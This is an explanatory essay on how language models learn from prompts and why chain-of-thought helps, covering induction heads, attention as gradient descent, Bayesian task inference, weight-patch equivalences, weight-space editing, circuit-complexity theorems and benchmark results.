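*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how these heads arise. The paper studies a modified transformer trained on a minimal version of the task. It proves that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and finds that three of them account for the appearance of the induction head. The time until the head appears grows roughly with the square of the context length.

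The main objection is that the evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they describe this evidence as correlational. Models may learn a general ability to combine layers at about the same point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

The measure also misses some improvements in in-context learning. The advantage at the 500th token hardly varies with model size and stays flat for the rest of training. Yet large models follow flipped labels much better than small ones, and the OLMo model that Yang and colleagues studied needed trillions of training tokens before it could combine two word endings, a task in which copying the ending of the nearest example gives the wrong answer. Induction heads convincingly explain how models continue patterns, but probably not everything that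 people call in-context learning.

### Running a learning algorithm on the prompt

Copying also cannot produce an answer that is nowhere in the prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then gives 3. The natural answer is 6, which the model has to compute.

A conventional machine-learning program would fit a rule, y = wx, by gradient descent. It starts from some value of w, measures the error on the examples and moves w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With w starting at 0 and a step size of 0.2, the calculation is short. The error is

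L(w) = ½ [(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

and its slope at w = 0 is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. One step changes w to 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention layer can get the same result without ever calculating w. Standard attention converts its scores into proportions that add up to one. "Linear" attention, a simplified version that theorists like to study, uses the raw scores. It multiplies the query by each example's input to get a score, then uses the scores to weight the examples' outputs:

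0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The answers agree because both methods do the same multiplications in a different order. Writing x_q for the query, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the examples,

(0.2 Σ yᵢxᵢ) × x_q = 0.2 Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x_q)

On the left, the program learns a weight and then applies it. On the right, the layer compares the query with every example and adds up the results. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions. (They average the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so their step size here would be 0.4.)

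One step from zero lands on the right value only because the step size, 0.2, equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 1/(1 + 4). If the prompt also pairs 3 with 6 and the step size stays the same, w becomes 5.6 and the prediction for 3 is 16.8 instead of 6. Several smaller steps would fix this, and a network could take one in each layer.

To test whether training produces such a network, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. Its predictions almost matched those of one gradient step with the best step size, and both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the trained weights with their hand-built ones without losing accuracy. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows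 that a layer of this kind cannot do better than one gradient step on such problems.

Larger networks seem to use a different method. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a standard 16-layer transformer on regression problems. Its predictions were much closer to those of least squares, which calculates the best fit exactly, than to those of one step of gradient descent. In the example with three pairs, least squares still gives 6. Akyürek and colleagues also found signs of the fitted weights in the activations of later layers, so the network may be solving for w along the way.

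All these networks were trained only on regression problems set out as neat pairs, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the theory shows that a transformer can simulate gradient descent, but falls well short of showing that language models do so. For example, the hand-built weights look unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the numbers in some matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer values near zero.

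Shen and colleagues then compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B. They put up to eight demonstrations in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations. The two methods favoured different next tokens. Reordering the demonstrations in the prompt changed the model's predictions less than switching to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. When sorting news stories by topic, the fine-tuned model reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

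Shen and colleagues base their most general argument on the order of the demonstrations. A gradient step on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so order cannot matter. Language models, however, often answer differently when someone rearranges the demonstrations. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time would also be sensitive to order, but Shen and colleagues found that prompting was considerably more sensitive than the versions of gradient descent they tried.

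This is strong evidence against the claim that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that some part of the network does something like a gradient step, because the researchers could test only a few likely parts. The toy calculation shows that attention with fixed weights can generalise from examples to a new answer, but it does not show that a language model uses this method when it sorts emails.

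### Working out which task is under way

Shen and colleagues also summarise a 2021 proposal by Xie and colleagues about how a model uses what it learned in training. Ordinary text contains a huge number of tasks, such as translating, reviewing and answering quiz questions. Under this proposal, the demonstrations help the model infer which of these tasks the prompt involves, and the model predicts accordingly. The inference approximates Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each task was at the start with how well it explains the demonstrations.

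Take a prompt of film reviews with flipped labels. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 0.01 to "the labels are flipped" and 0.99 to "the labels are normal". Suppose also that a praising review marked "negative" is nine times as likely if the labels are flipped. This would be true if 90% of labels follow whichever scheme is in use and 10% are mistakes. Each such example multiplies the odds by nine, so after n examples

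odds of flipped labels = (0.01 / 0.99) × 9ⁿ

| Flipped examples | Odds | Probability that labels are flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45.0% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88.0% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 98.5% |

The probability passes one half between the second and third examples. Every example carries the same weight of evidence, but the first moves the probability by only 7 points, while the second and third move it by about 37 and 43.

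The change in behaviour is sharper still if software always picks the most probable token, because the model then gives the normal label after two examples and the reversed one after three. Someone who tested the prompt with two examples would see no sign of this change, although the model's internal estimate that the labels are reversed would already have risen from 1% to 45%. Gradual evidence and a threshold are therefore enough to produce a sudden reversal, without a special mechanism that switches on.

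Lowering the starting probability to 1 in 10,000 delays the reversal by only two examples, to between the fourth and fifth.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from the regression experiments, where researchers choose how to generate the problems and so can calculate the ideal Bayesian answer exactly. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers came closer to this answer as they got wider and deeper. The account also explains why random labels did little harm in some few-shot tests, since the reviews and the format may be enough to identify the task.

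The main objection is that the account is too easy to fit to any result. Researchers can't look up a language model's starting probabilities, so they can choose ones that produce whatever curve the experiment found. The values needed may also be strange. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed hundreds of flipped examples before it handled reversed labels nearly as well as normal ones. If the reversed reading started with a probability of 0.01 and became the more likely one at the 200th example, each example would have to multiply its odds by only about 1.02. An ideal reasoner would surely learn more than that from seeing a glowing review marked "negative". The model could instead have started with a far stronger assumption that the labels were normal, but if each example multiplied the odds of the reversed reading by nine, those odds would have to start at around 1 in 9²⁰⁰.

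The effect of example order is also a problem for the Bayesian account. When examples are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their contributions, so their order does not affect the result. A language model that changes its answer when the examples are reordered therefore performs Bayesian inference only roughly, at best. A defender can reasonably reply that order carries information in ordinary text, where later sentences often correct earlier ones, but this makes the account harder to test.

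### Context as a temporary weight patch

The equation of Dherin and colleagues replaces a context with an adjustment to the MLP weights, and that adjustment is easy to derive.

Let A be the vector that enters the MLP without the context, and let ΔA be what the context adds to it through attention. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. For a patch ΔW to replace the context, it must satisfy

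(W + ΔW)A = W(A + ΔA)

Subtracting WA from both sides leaves ΔW A = W ΔA. One matrix with this property is

ΔW = W ΔA Aᵀ / |A|²

where Aᵀ is A written as a row and |A|² is the sum of its squared entries. To check it, multiply both sides by A. On the right, AᵀA equals |A|², so the two cancel and leave W ΔA.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let A = (1, 1) and ΔA = (2, 0).

- With the context, the input is (3, 1), and multiplying it by W gives (5, 10).
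- For the patch, W ΔA = (2, 6) and |A|² = 2, so ΔW has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3).
- The patched matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 4). Multiplying the original input (1, 1) by it also gives (5, 10).

If we keep this patch but change the query so that A = (1, −1), the patch no longer works. When the context again adds (2, 0), the correct result is (1, 8), but the patched matrix gives (−1, 2), the same as the unpatched matrix. The patch acts only on the part of an input that points in the direction of the original A, and (1, −1) has no part in that direction.

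The patch also changes within a single reply, because each new token brings different activations and more context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* represents this with a separate ΔW for every position in the text.

This simple derivation leaves out some features of real models. In particular, part of the signal bypasses the MLP and rejoins its output, so the context has an effect there that a change to W cannot reproduce. In older designs, changing a constant that the MLP adds at the end could reproduce this effect, but many modern designs have no such constant. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) solves this for Google's Gemma models by also patching a set of numbers that scales the MLP's output. The paper then proves that suitable patches exist for all the layers of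 a network together, and extends the method to the designs behind Llama, Mistral, Qwen and others.

Researchers tested the patching method on a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights. The prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they calculated fresh patches to replace the prompt and everything written so far, then ran the patched model with no context. With 32-bit arithmetic, every token matched the original model's output. With a less precise 16-bit format, the basic method matched 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version matched all of them. The method also worked on a larger Gemma 3 model with images in the prompt, and on the Falcon model.

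These results confirm the algebra in working models, but they don't show how a model learns from its prompt. To find the patches, the algorithm runs the original model with the full context, records what every layer produces, and then works backwards to weights that would have produced the same outputs. Someone who had only the patches could not have worked out the model's answer to a new question. Infinitely many other patches would also give the same output. Goldwaser and colleagues state that their proof does not show that transformers carry out this procedure as a learning algorithm.

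Nor does the equivalence amount to lasting learning, since the model never stores a patch and the next user gets the original W.

### Writing a prompt's effect into the weights

An obvious way to try to make the effect permanent is to calculate one patch and keep it, but the small example suggests that this will work badly. Skianis and Likas (2026) tried a version of this in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using six simple tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. The patched model averaged 12.8%, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model with 16 examples in its prompt. They note that a better implementation might do better.

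Skianis and Likas used a more flexible method in their main experiments, called weight-space programming, in which a strong AI model rewrites a weaker model's weights directly, without gradient descent. They gave the editing model 16 examples of a task and let it run the weaker model up to 50 times. The editors included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the weaker model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. Before editing, the weaker model scored close to zero without examples in its prompt. After editing, it averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% with just the question in its prompt, counting only the runs that finished.

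The editors usually began by measuring how the examples shifted the weaker model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Earlier researchers had named this shift a "task vector". The editors then altered the weights so that the MLP would add the same shift without the examples. In the neatest edits, a few units added the vector whenever they detected the question's format. Fable 5.1 typically changed about 8,500 parameters, or 0.002% of the model.

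Skianis and Likas also applied the method to chain-of-thought prompting. They used a larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The editors received 16 worked solutions but no instruction about reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unedited, question only | 40.8% |
| Unedited, with "Let's think step by step" | 59.0% |
| Unedited, with 16 worked solutions | 67.4% |
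| Edited, question only | 59.1% |
| Edited, with "Let's think step by step" | 58.4% |

The edit helped about as much as the phrase did, and adding the phrase after the edit brought no further gain. Almost every reply from the edited model contained reasoning. The results are averages over four runs of 200 problems each, so differences of a point or two mean little. The edited model still did worse than the model given worked solutions in its prompt.

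Matching scores are poor evidence that the weight edit and the phrase work by the same mechanism, because different internal changes can evidently produce much the same behaviour. In one run, the edit shifted the activations in nearly the same direction as the phrase, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. In another run the similarity was only 0.16, yet that model answered 57% of the problems correctly.

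The edits are also more brittle than prompts. When Skianis and Likas changed the wording around the questions in the word tasks, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples still got 89%. The units responded more to the prompt's layout than to the task. Telling GPT-6 Astra that its edit would be tested on four particular wordings raised the edit's average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but it still did poorly on other wordings. A few large edits did serious damage. One made a bigger model 99% accurate at giving the last letter of a word but ruined its ability to predict ordinary text.

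The comparison with fine-tuning also needs some care, because the editors already knew what antonyms and capitals are, and many wrote extra examples for their own use. When Skianis and Likas limited the editors they tested to the original 16 examples, those editors scored somewhat below ordinary fine-tuning on average.

Weight-space programming therefore supports a limited version of the patch account. A lasting change to the weights can reproduce much of what a prompt does, but an outside system has to find that change and apply it. The change is then part of θ, so it remains after the context is cleared.

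### Which accounts compete

Akyürek and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that one can study the same system at different levels. For example, a description of what a calculator computes does not conflict with a description of its circuits. The Bayesian account mostly concerns which answer a model should reach from its prompt. Gradient descent and least squares are procedures for reaching an answer, and induction heads are parts of the network that could carry out a procedure.

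Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent. Suppose each token in the attention sum is a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that token. Multiplying two such lists gives 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x_q) then keeps only the outputs that followed an earlier copy of the query token, which is what an induction head does. With numbers in place of tokens, the same sum extends a trend. When they fed in each input and output as separate tokens, the first layer of their network learned to join neighbouring tokens before the second layer took a gradient step, much as a previous-token head links neighbouring tokens for an induction head to use.

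Bayesian inference and regression can also give the same prediction. If the true weights and the noise follow normal distributions, the ideal Bayesian prediction is the same as that of least squares with a penalty on large weights. A network that calculates it is doing both regression and Bayesian inference, and neither description is more correct than the other.

The weight patch is compatible with all the other explanations. The equation holds whether the attention layers are copying, fitting a line or doing something nobody has thought of, so no experiment on a model's behaviour could favour it over the others.

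Two accounts truly disagree when they predict different outputs. One gradient step and least squares give 16.8 and 6 for the same three pairs, so the model's answer can distinguish them. Copying by similarity and Bayesian inference can also be distinguished in principle. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews with flipped labels and then asks about a restaurant review. If the model copies the label of the most similar example, the reversal should weaken as the query becomes less like the film reviews. If it has inferred that labels are flipped in general, the reversal should carry over almost fully. The result may well vary between models, and even between tasks in the same model, since a network has many heads and need not use one method for every prompt.

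## Why writing out steps changes the answer

Induction heads, regression and Bayesian inference describe what a network might do while it processes a prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model also writes text that it then processes along with the question.

Wei and colleagues define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. If z stands for these steps, the probability that the model writes them and then the answer y is

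p(z, y | x, c; θ) = p(z | x, c; θ) × p(y | x, c, z; θ)

Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or demonstrations in the context c to make z likely to contain useful steps. This can change the answer because the last factor depends on z.

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the order is the other way round. With e for the explanation,

p(y, e | x, c; θ) = p(y | x, c; θ) × p(e | x, c, y; θ)

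and the term for y no longer contains any reasoning. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give an example. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Llama-3.1-8B opened with "16 liters", reached 15 in the explanation that followed, and then kept going until it was back at 16. Mathstral, a model of similar size trained for mathematics, worked through the quantities first and answered 15.

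When the examples in a few-shot prompt show only answers, a model usually answers without writing out any steps, but a reasoning model writes out many steps even without being prompted to.

### The original experiments

Wei and colleagues wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and put them in front of each test question. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the answers. They tried this on five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, with between 350 million and 540 billion weights. Kojima and colleagues then dropped the demonstrations and used only the phrase "Let's think step by step", on 12 sets of questions. Some of the results, in percent correct:

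| Test | Model | Demonstrations | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | PaLM 540B | 8 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | 8 | 15.6 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | None | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | text-davinci-002 | None | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Following three shuffled objects | text-davinci-002 | None | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | text-davinci-002 | None | 68.8 | 64.6 |

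PaLM scored 56.9% with eight examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning on such problems. This was slightly better than the 55% scored by a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned on them and paired with a second model to check its answers.

Wei and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from LaMDA. Of the correct answers, 48 followed from sound reasoning and two were right by chance. Of the wrong answers, 46% came from nearly correct reasoning, with an arithmetic slip or a missing step, and the rest involved serious misunderstandings. Sound reasoning and correct answers usually went together, but this alone does not show that the reasoning produced the answers.

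Writing out steps at first helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. The threshold has since fallen a long way, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights, now benefits considerably from being prompted to write out steps.

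Some of the early gains depended on how the model was asked for its final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, Kojima and colleagues' phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% must partly reflect answers in an unusable form. When the researchers asked for the answer with the simpler words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the steps and 52.3% with them. The same change in wording hardly affected the gain on GSM8K.

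The wording of the request matters too. On MultiArith, the full phrase gave 78.7%, while "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a longer phrase that gave 82.0%.

### Layers and written tokens

Within a single pass through the model, attention lets a token use what earlier tokens computed in lower layers, so information only moves up through the layers. If each calculation needs the result of the one before, the model has to fit all of them into its layers (96 in GPT-3) before it produces the next token. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but does not increase the number of calculations it can do one after another.

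Writing a token gets round this limit, because a result from the top layer goes back into the bottom layer as part of the text. If GPT-3, which has 96 layers, writes 50 tokens before its answer, up to 51 × 96 = 4,896 layers can work one after another. But a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while the model represents it internally with 12,288 numbers. The model therefore has to write out whatever its bottom layers will need later.

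Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2, and someone makes six swaps:

| Positions swapped | Ball before | Ball after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 | 3 |

A model that answers step by step writes something like the right-hand column. Each new entry depends only on the entry above it and the next swap. The same small operation works for six swaps or six hundred, so a longer list only requires more writing.

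To answer at once, the model has to get from the list of swaps to "position 3" in a single pass. It could follow the ball one swap at a time through the layers, but a long list would need more layers than it has. Combining neighbouring swaps would be quicker. The first two swaps together send a ball in position 2 to position 1, the next two send a ball in position 1 to position 5, and the last two send a ball in position 5 to position 3. The network can work on all three pairs at the same time, but the ball's position is not yet available when it handles the later pairs, so it has to work out where each pair sends all five positions. Two more rounds then join the three results into one.

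Each round roughly halves the number of items, so n swaps need about log₂ n rounds. Six swaps need three rounds, and a thousand need ten. If each round took four layers, a 96-layer network could run 24 rounds, enough for more than 16 million swaps.

A shortage of layers cannot fully explain why models fail on short lists. On Kojima and colleagues' test with three shuffled objects, text-davinci-002 scored 31.3% without steps, which is no better than guessing. A large model almost certainly has enough layers for such a small problem. The model had probably never learned to combine swaps in parallel, though it could already move one object once. Written steps therefore seem both to allow a longer sequence of calculations and to break the task into pieces that the existing weights can handle.

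Writing out steps also lets errors spread. In the shuffled-object questions, each written position is the input to the next line, so one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. A model that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Even when it wrote out steps, text-davinci-002 got almost half of the shuffled-object questions wrong.

### What theorists have proved

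Theorists have made the argument about layers precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that even this class includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers.

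*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main results, which concern transformers with a fixed number of layers, mostly using arithmetic whose precision grows slowly with the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
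| In proportion to n | Everything computable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The last three rows include results for a simplified form of attention, which averages over the highest-scoring tokens.

The row for log n tokens means that a few steps may add nothing in theory. For an input of a thousand tokens, log₂ n is about ten. The row for polynomially many tokens comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Polynomial time is the usual definition of efficient computation, so a transformer allowed to write enough tokens can, in principle, solve any problem that an ordinary computer program can solve efficiently.

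The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. Each written token records what the machine did in one step, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so before the next step it must reconstruct the symbol in the current cell:

1. It adds up all the recorded movements to find the machine's current position.
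2. It looks back for the last time the machine was there.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that time.

Attention is well suited to this kind of looking back. In the construction, the chain of thought lengthens the calculation and serves as its memory.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues consider a stricter case, in which precision does not grow with the input. Even then, a two-layer transformer can evaluate any circuit of polynomial size if it writes polynomially many tokens. Three of the four arithmetic problems in their experiments were inherently serial, and transformers could express the correct solution to those three only with a chain of thought. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Feng and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that writing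 out steps lets a model perform more sequential operations, and so solve problems that are otherwise too hard for a fixed number of layers.

The same comparison covers "latent thought", in which a model runs its layers repeatedly without writing anything. With the same number of rounds, such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can. In these theorems, the gain therefore comes from the extra rounds of computation, and writing out steps is one way to get them.

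All these results are about whether suitable weights exist. They do not show that training finds those weights, or that a model will choose helpful steps. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they can't explain a failure on three shuffled objects.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. To conclude that writing out steps lets it solve more, one also has to assume that some efficiently solvable problems lie outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether such problems exist as an open question in August 2026.

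For the cups, the relevant assumption is that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers of gates to grow in proportion to log n, which is just enough to combine the swaps in pairs. Most experts believe that the two classes differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the question a fundamental open problem. It names certain problems of combining rearrangements as candidates for being in NC¹ but not in TC⁰. Tracking five or more cups is such a problem. With four or fewer, a known shortcut puts the task within TC⁰, so a single pass would be enough in theory.

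*Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that, under standard assumptions, a transformer without a chain of thought cannot always tell whether two points in a network are connected, such as two stations on a railway map.

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overturned or settled several central questions in this field. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis said 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time. The refutation provides a faster algorithm for hard problems. It does not undermine the theorems about chains of thought, because that would require solving easy problems in a fixed number of layers.

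In November the same two companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The proof shows that circuits that add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute a certain function of a table of numbers. It does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹, which are classes of logical circuits. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), but even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because both lie inside P.

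As of October 7, none of the 40 groups of computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had a title suggesting a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Such proofs now appear quickly, so that could change soon. A proof that the classes differ would make the theorem about cups unconditional. If they are equal, some network with a fixed number of layers could follow any number of swaps in one pass, though training would still have to find its weights.

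One version of the argument needs no unproven assumption. If the precision of the arithmetic stays fixed as the input grows, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gate. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones. This is the same problem as one of Wei and colleagues' tests, in which a coin starts heads up, people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must determine which side is up at the end. A fixed-precision transformer therefore cannot solve this problem in one pass for every input length, but it can with enough written steps.

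The experiments with coins are roughly consistent with this explanation. PaLM 540B could answer without writing out steps when the questions were as short as the demonstrations, but it failed on longer ones. With written steps, it did considerably better on the longer questions, though not as well as on the short ones.

### Dots, late reasoning and faulty examples

The gains might have a more ordinary explanation. The model might just benefit from producing more tokens, or the worked solutions in the prompt might help it access relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested both explanations on GSM8K with LaMDA and PaLM.

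"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested the effect of extra tokens by having models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed about the same as with a direct answer. The argument about layers predicts this result for problems whose steps depend on each other. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer and only adds another position for parallel computation.

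The test has two weaknesses. An equation is much shorter than a solution in words, so the dots did not match the full length of a chain of thought. Also, nobody had trained these models to use dots. The experiment rules out a short run of meaningless tokens as the explanation for the gains in models without such training, but it does not show what a longer run, or training, might do.

To test whether the demonstrations helped only by reminding the models of relevant knowledge, the researchers moved the reasoning in each demonstration to after the answer. The prompt still contained all the reasoning, so any benefit from exposure to it should have remained. Again, accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. The reasoning evidently has to come before the answer to improve accuracy, as we would expect from the formula for z and y.

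A third variation had the model write only an equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, whose questions are harder to turn into equations. For those, writing sentences seems to help the model work out who has what before it starts the arithmetic.

It is harder to say how much the logic in the examples matters. The most direct test would be to replace their sound reasoning with faulty reasoning in the same format. If accuracy stayed about the same, the examples would mainly be prompting the model to write out steps, and the logic would come from its weights.

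Several results suggest that most of the gain comes from writing out steps, not from copying the reasoning in the examples. Kojima and colleagues' phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no reasoning to copy, yet it raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Using eight worked examples instead raised it to 48.7%, so the phrase alone was enough for most of the gain. Wei and colleagues had three people write solutions in their own styles, and each set beat the answers-only prompt by a wide margin.

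Pushkin and colleagues also unintentionally used some faulty examples. They had each model solve thousands of practice problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers and used random ones as demonstrations. They found that some of the solutions reached the right number without justifying it. Llama-3.1-8B still improved from 67.3% with no demonstrations to between 72.8% and 77.7% with its own solutions, depending on how many it was given. So a few bad examples among good ones do limited harm. A prompt made up entirely of faulty reasoning would be a much harder test.

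Newer evidence separates the effect of reasoning from that of length more directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open-weight models for only a final answer. Many wrote more than a few words anyway. Some of these longer replies contained at least one real reasoning step, while most of the others just repeated the question or added similar padding. On GSM8K, the share of replies with such a step explained 66% of the variation in how much models gained from being free to write, while the share of long replies explained only 41%. Longer replies were more accurate chiefly because they more often contained reasoning.

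### Where steps help

If written steps work by feeding results back into the model, they should help most when later steps depend on earlier ones. The early results broadly fit this prediction. Gains were large for multi-step arithmetic, joining letters and tracking objects. On the easiest problems in Wei and colleagues' tests, which take a single calculation, the change was negative or very small. Kojima and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 72.2% to 69.6% on a set of simple addition and subtraction problems.

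Questions that mainly test knowledge benefit less from written steps. In CommonsenseQA, for example, a model must choose where someone would go to be among people, from options such as a desert and a populated area. This takes little computation, and a model that reasons at length can end up accepting several of the options, as Kojima and colleagues found in some of the errors. Their phrase lowered the CommonsenseQA score by about four points, and Wei and colleagues' worked examples barely raised PaLM's score.

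Writing out steps helps on some tasks outside mathematics but adds little on others. With worked examples, PaLM 540B reached 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. That task involves comparing two or three facts, such as which sport a player plays and which sport the described event belongs to. Yet on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points. Perhaps the models could already connect two passages in one pass, which left little for the steps to add.

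Asking for reasoning can also interfere with the rest of the task. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at six levels. On one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. On the last level, which required answers in JSON, a strict data format, most of the open-weight models lost between 14 and 27 points. The reasoning took up room that the answer needed, and the share of valid answers from Mistral-7B fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Such a score mostly reflects a formatting failure and is weak evidence of whether the model's spatial reasoning got worse.

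### What the request adds now

In 2022, models often answered arithmetic questions with just a number. Many models now write out their working without being asked, because their training data contains so much of it. Prompting these models to think step by step is therefore redundant.

Pushkin and colleagues measured this on GSM8K with three models from 2024. They compared the bare question, the question with Kojima and colleagues' phrase, and prompts with one to 16 worked examples from the benchmark's own training set. In percent correct:

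| Model | Question only | With the phrase | Best result with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The phrase added 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen, which are both strong at mathematics, and 14.1 for Llama, which more often starts with an answer. Worked examples had tripled PaLM's score four years earlier, but they lowered Mathstral's by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a capable model because it has to imitate someone else's style and layout while solving the problem. Consistent with this, Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions, about the same as with no examples.

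Part of the apparent harm can come from the scoring. With one worked example, Qwen got 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the benchmark's special format, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. Developers still commonly report results with worked examples, so published scores may understate what some models can do.

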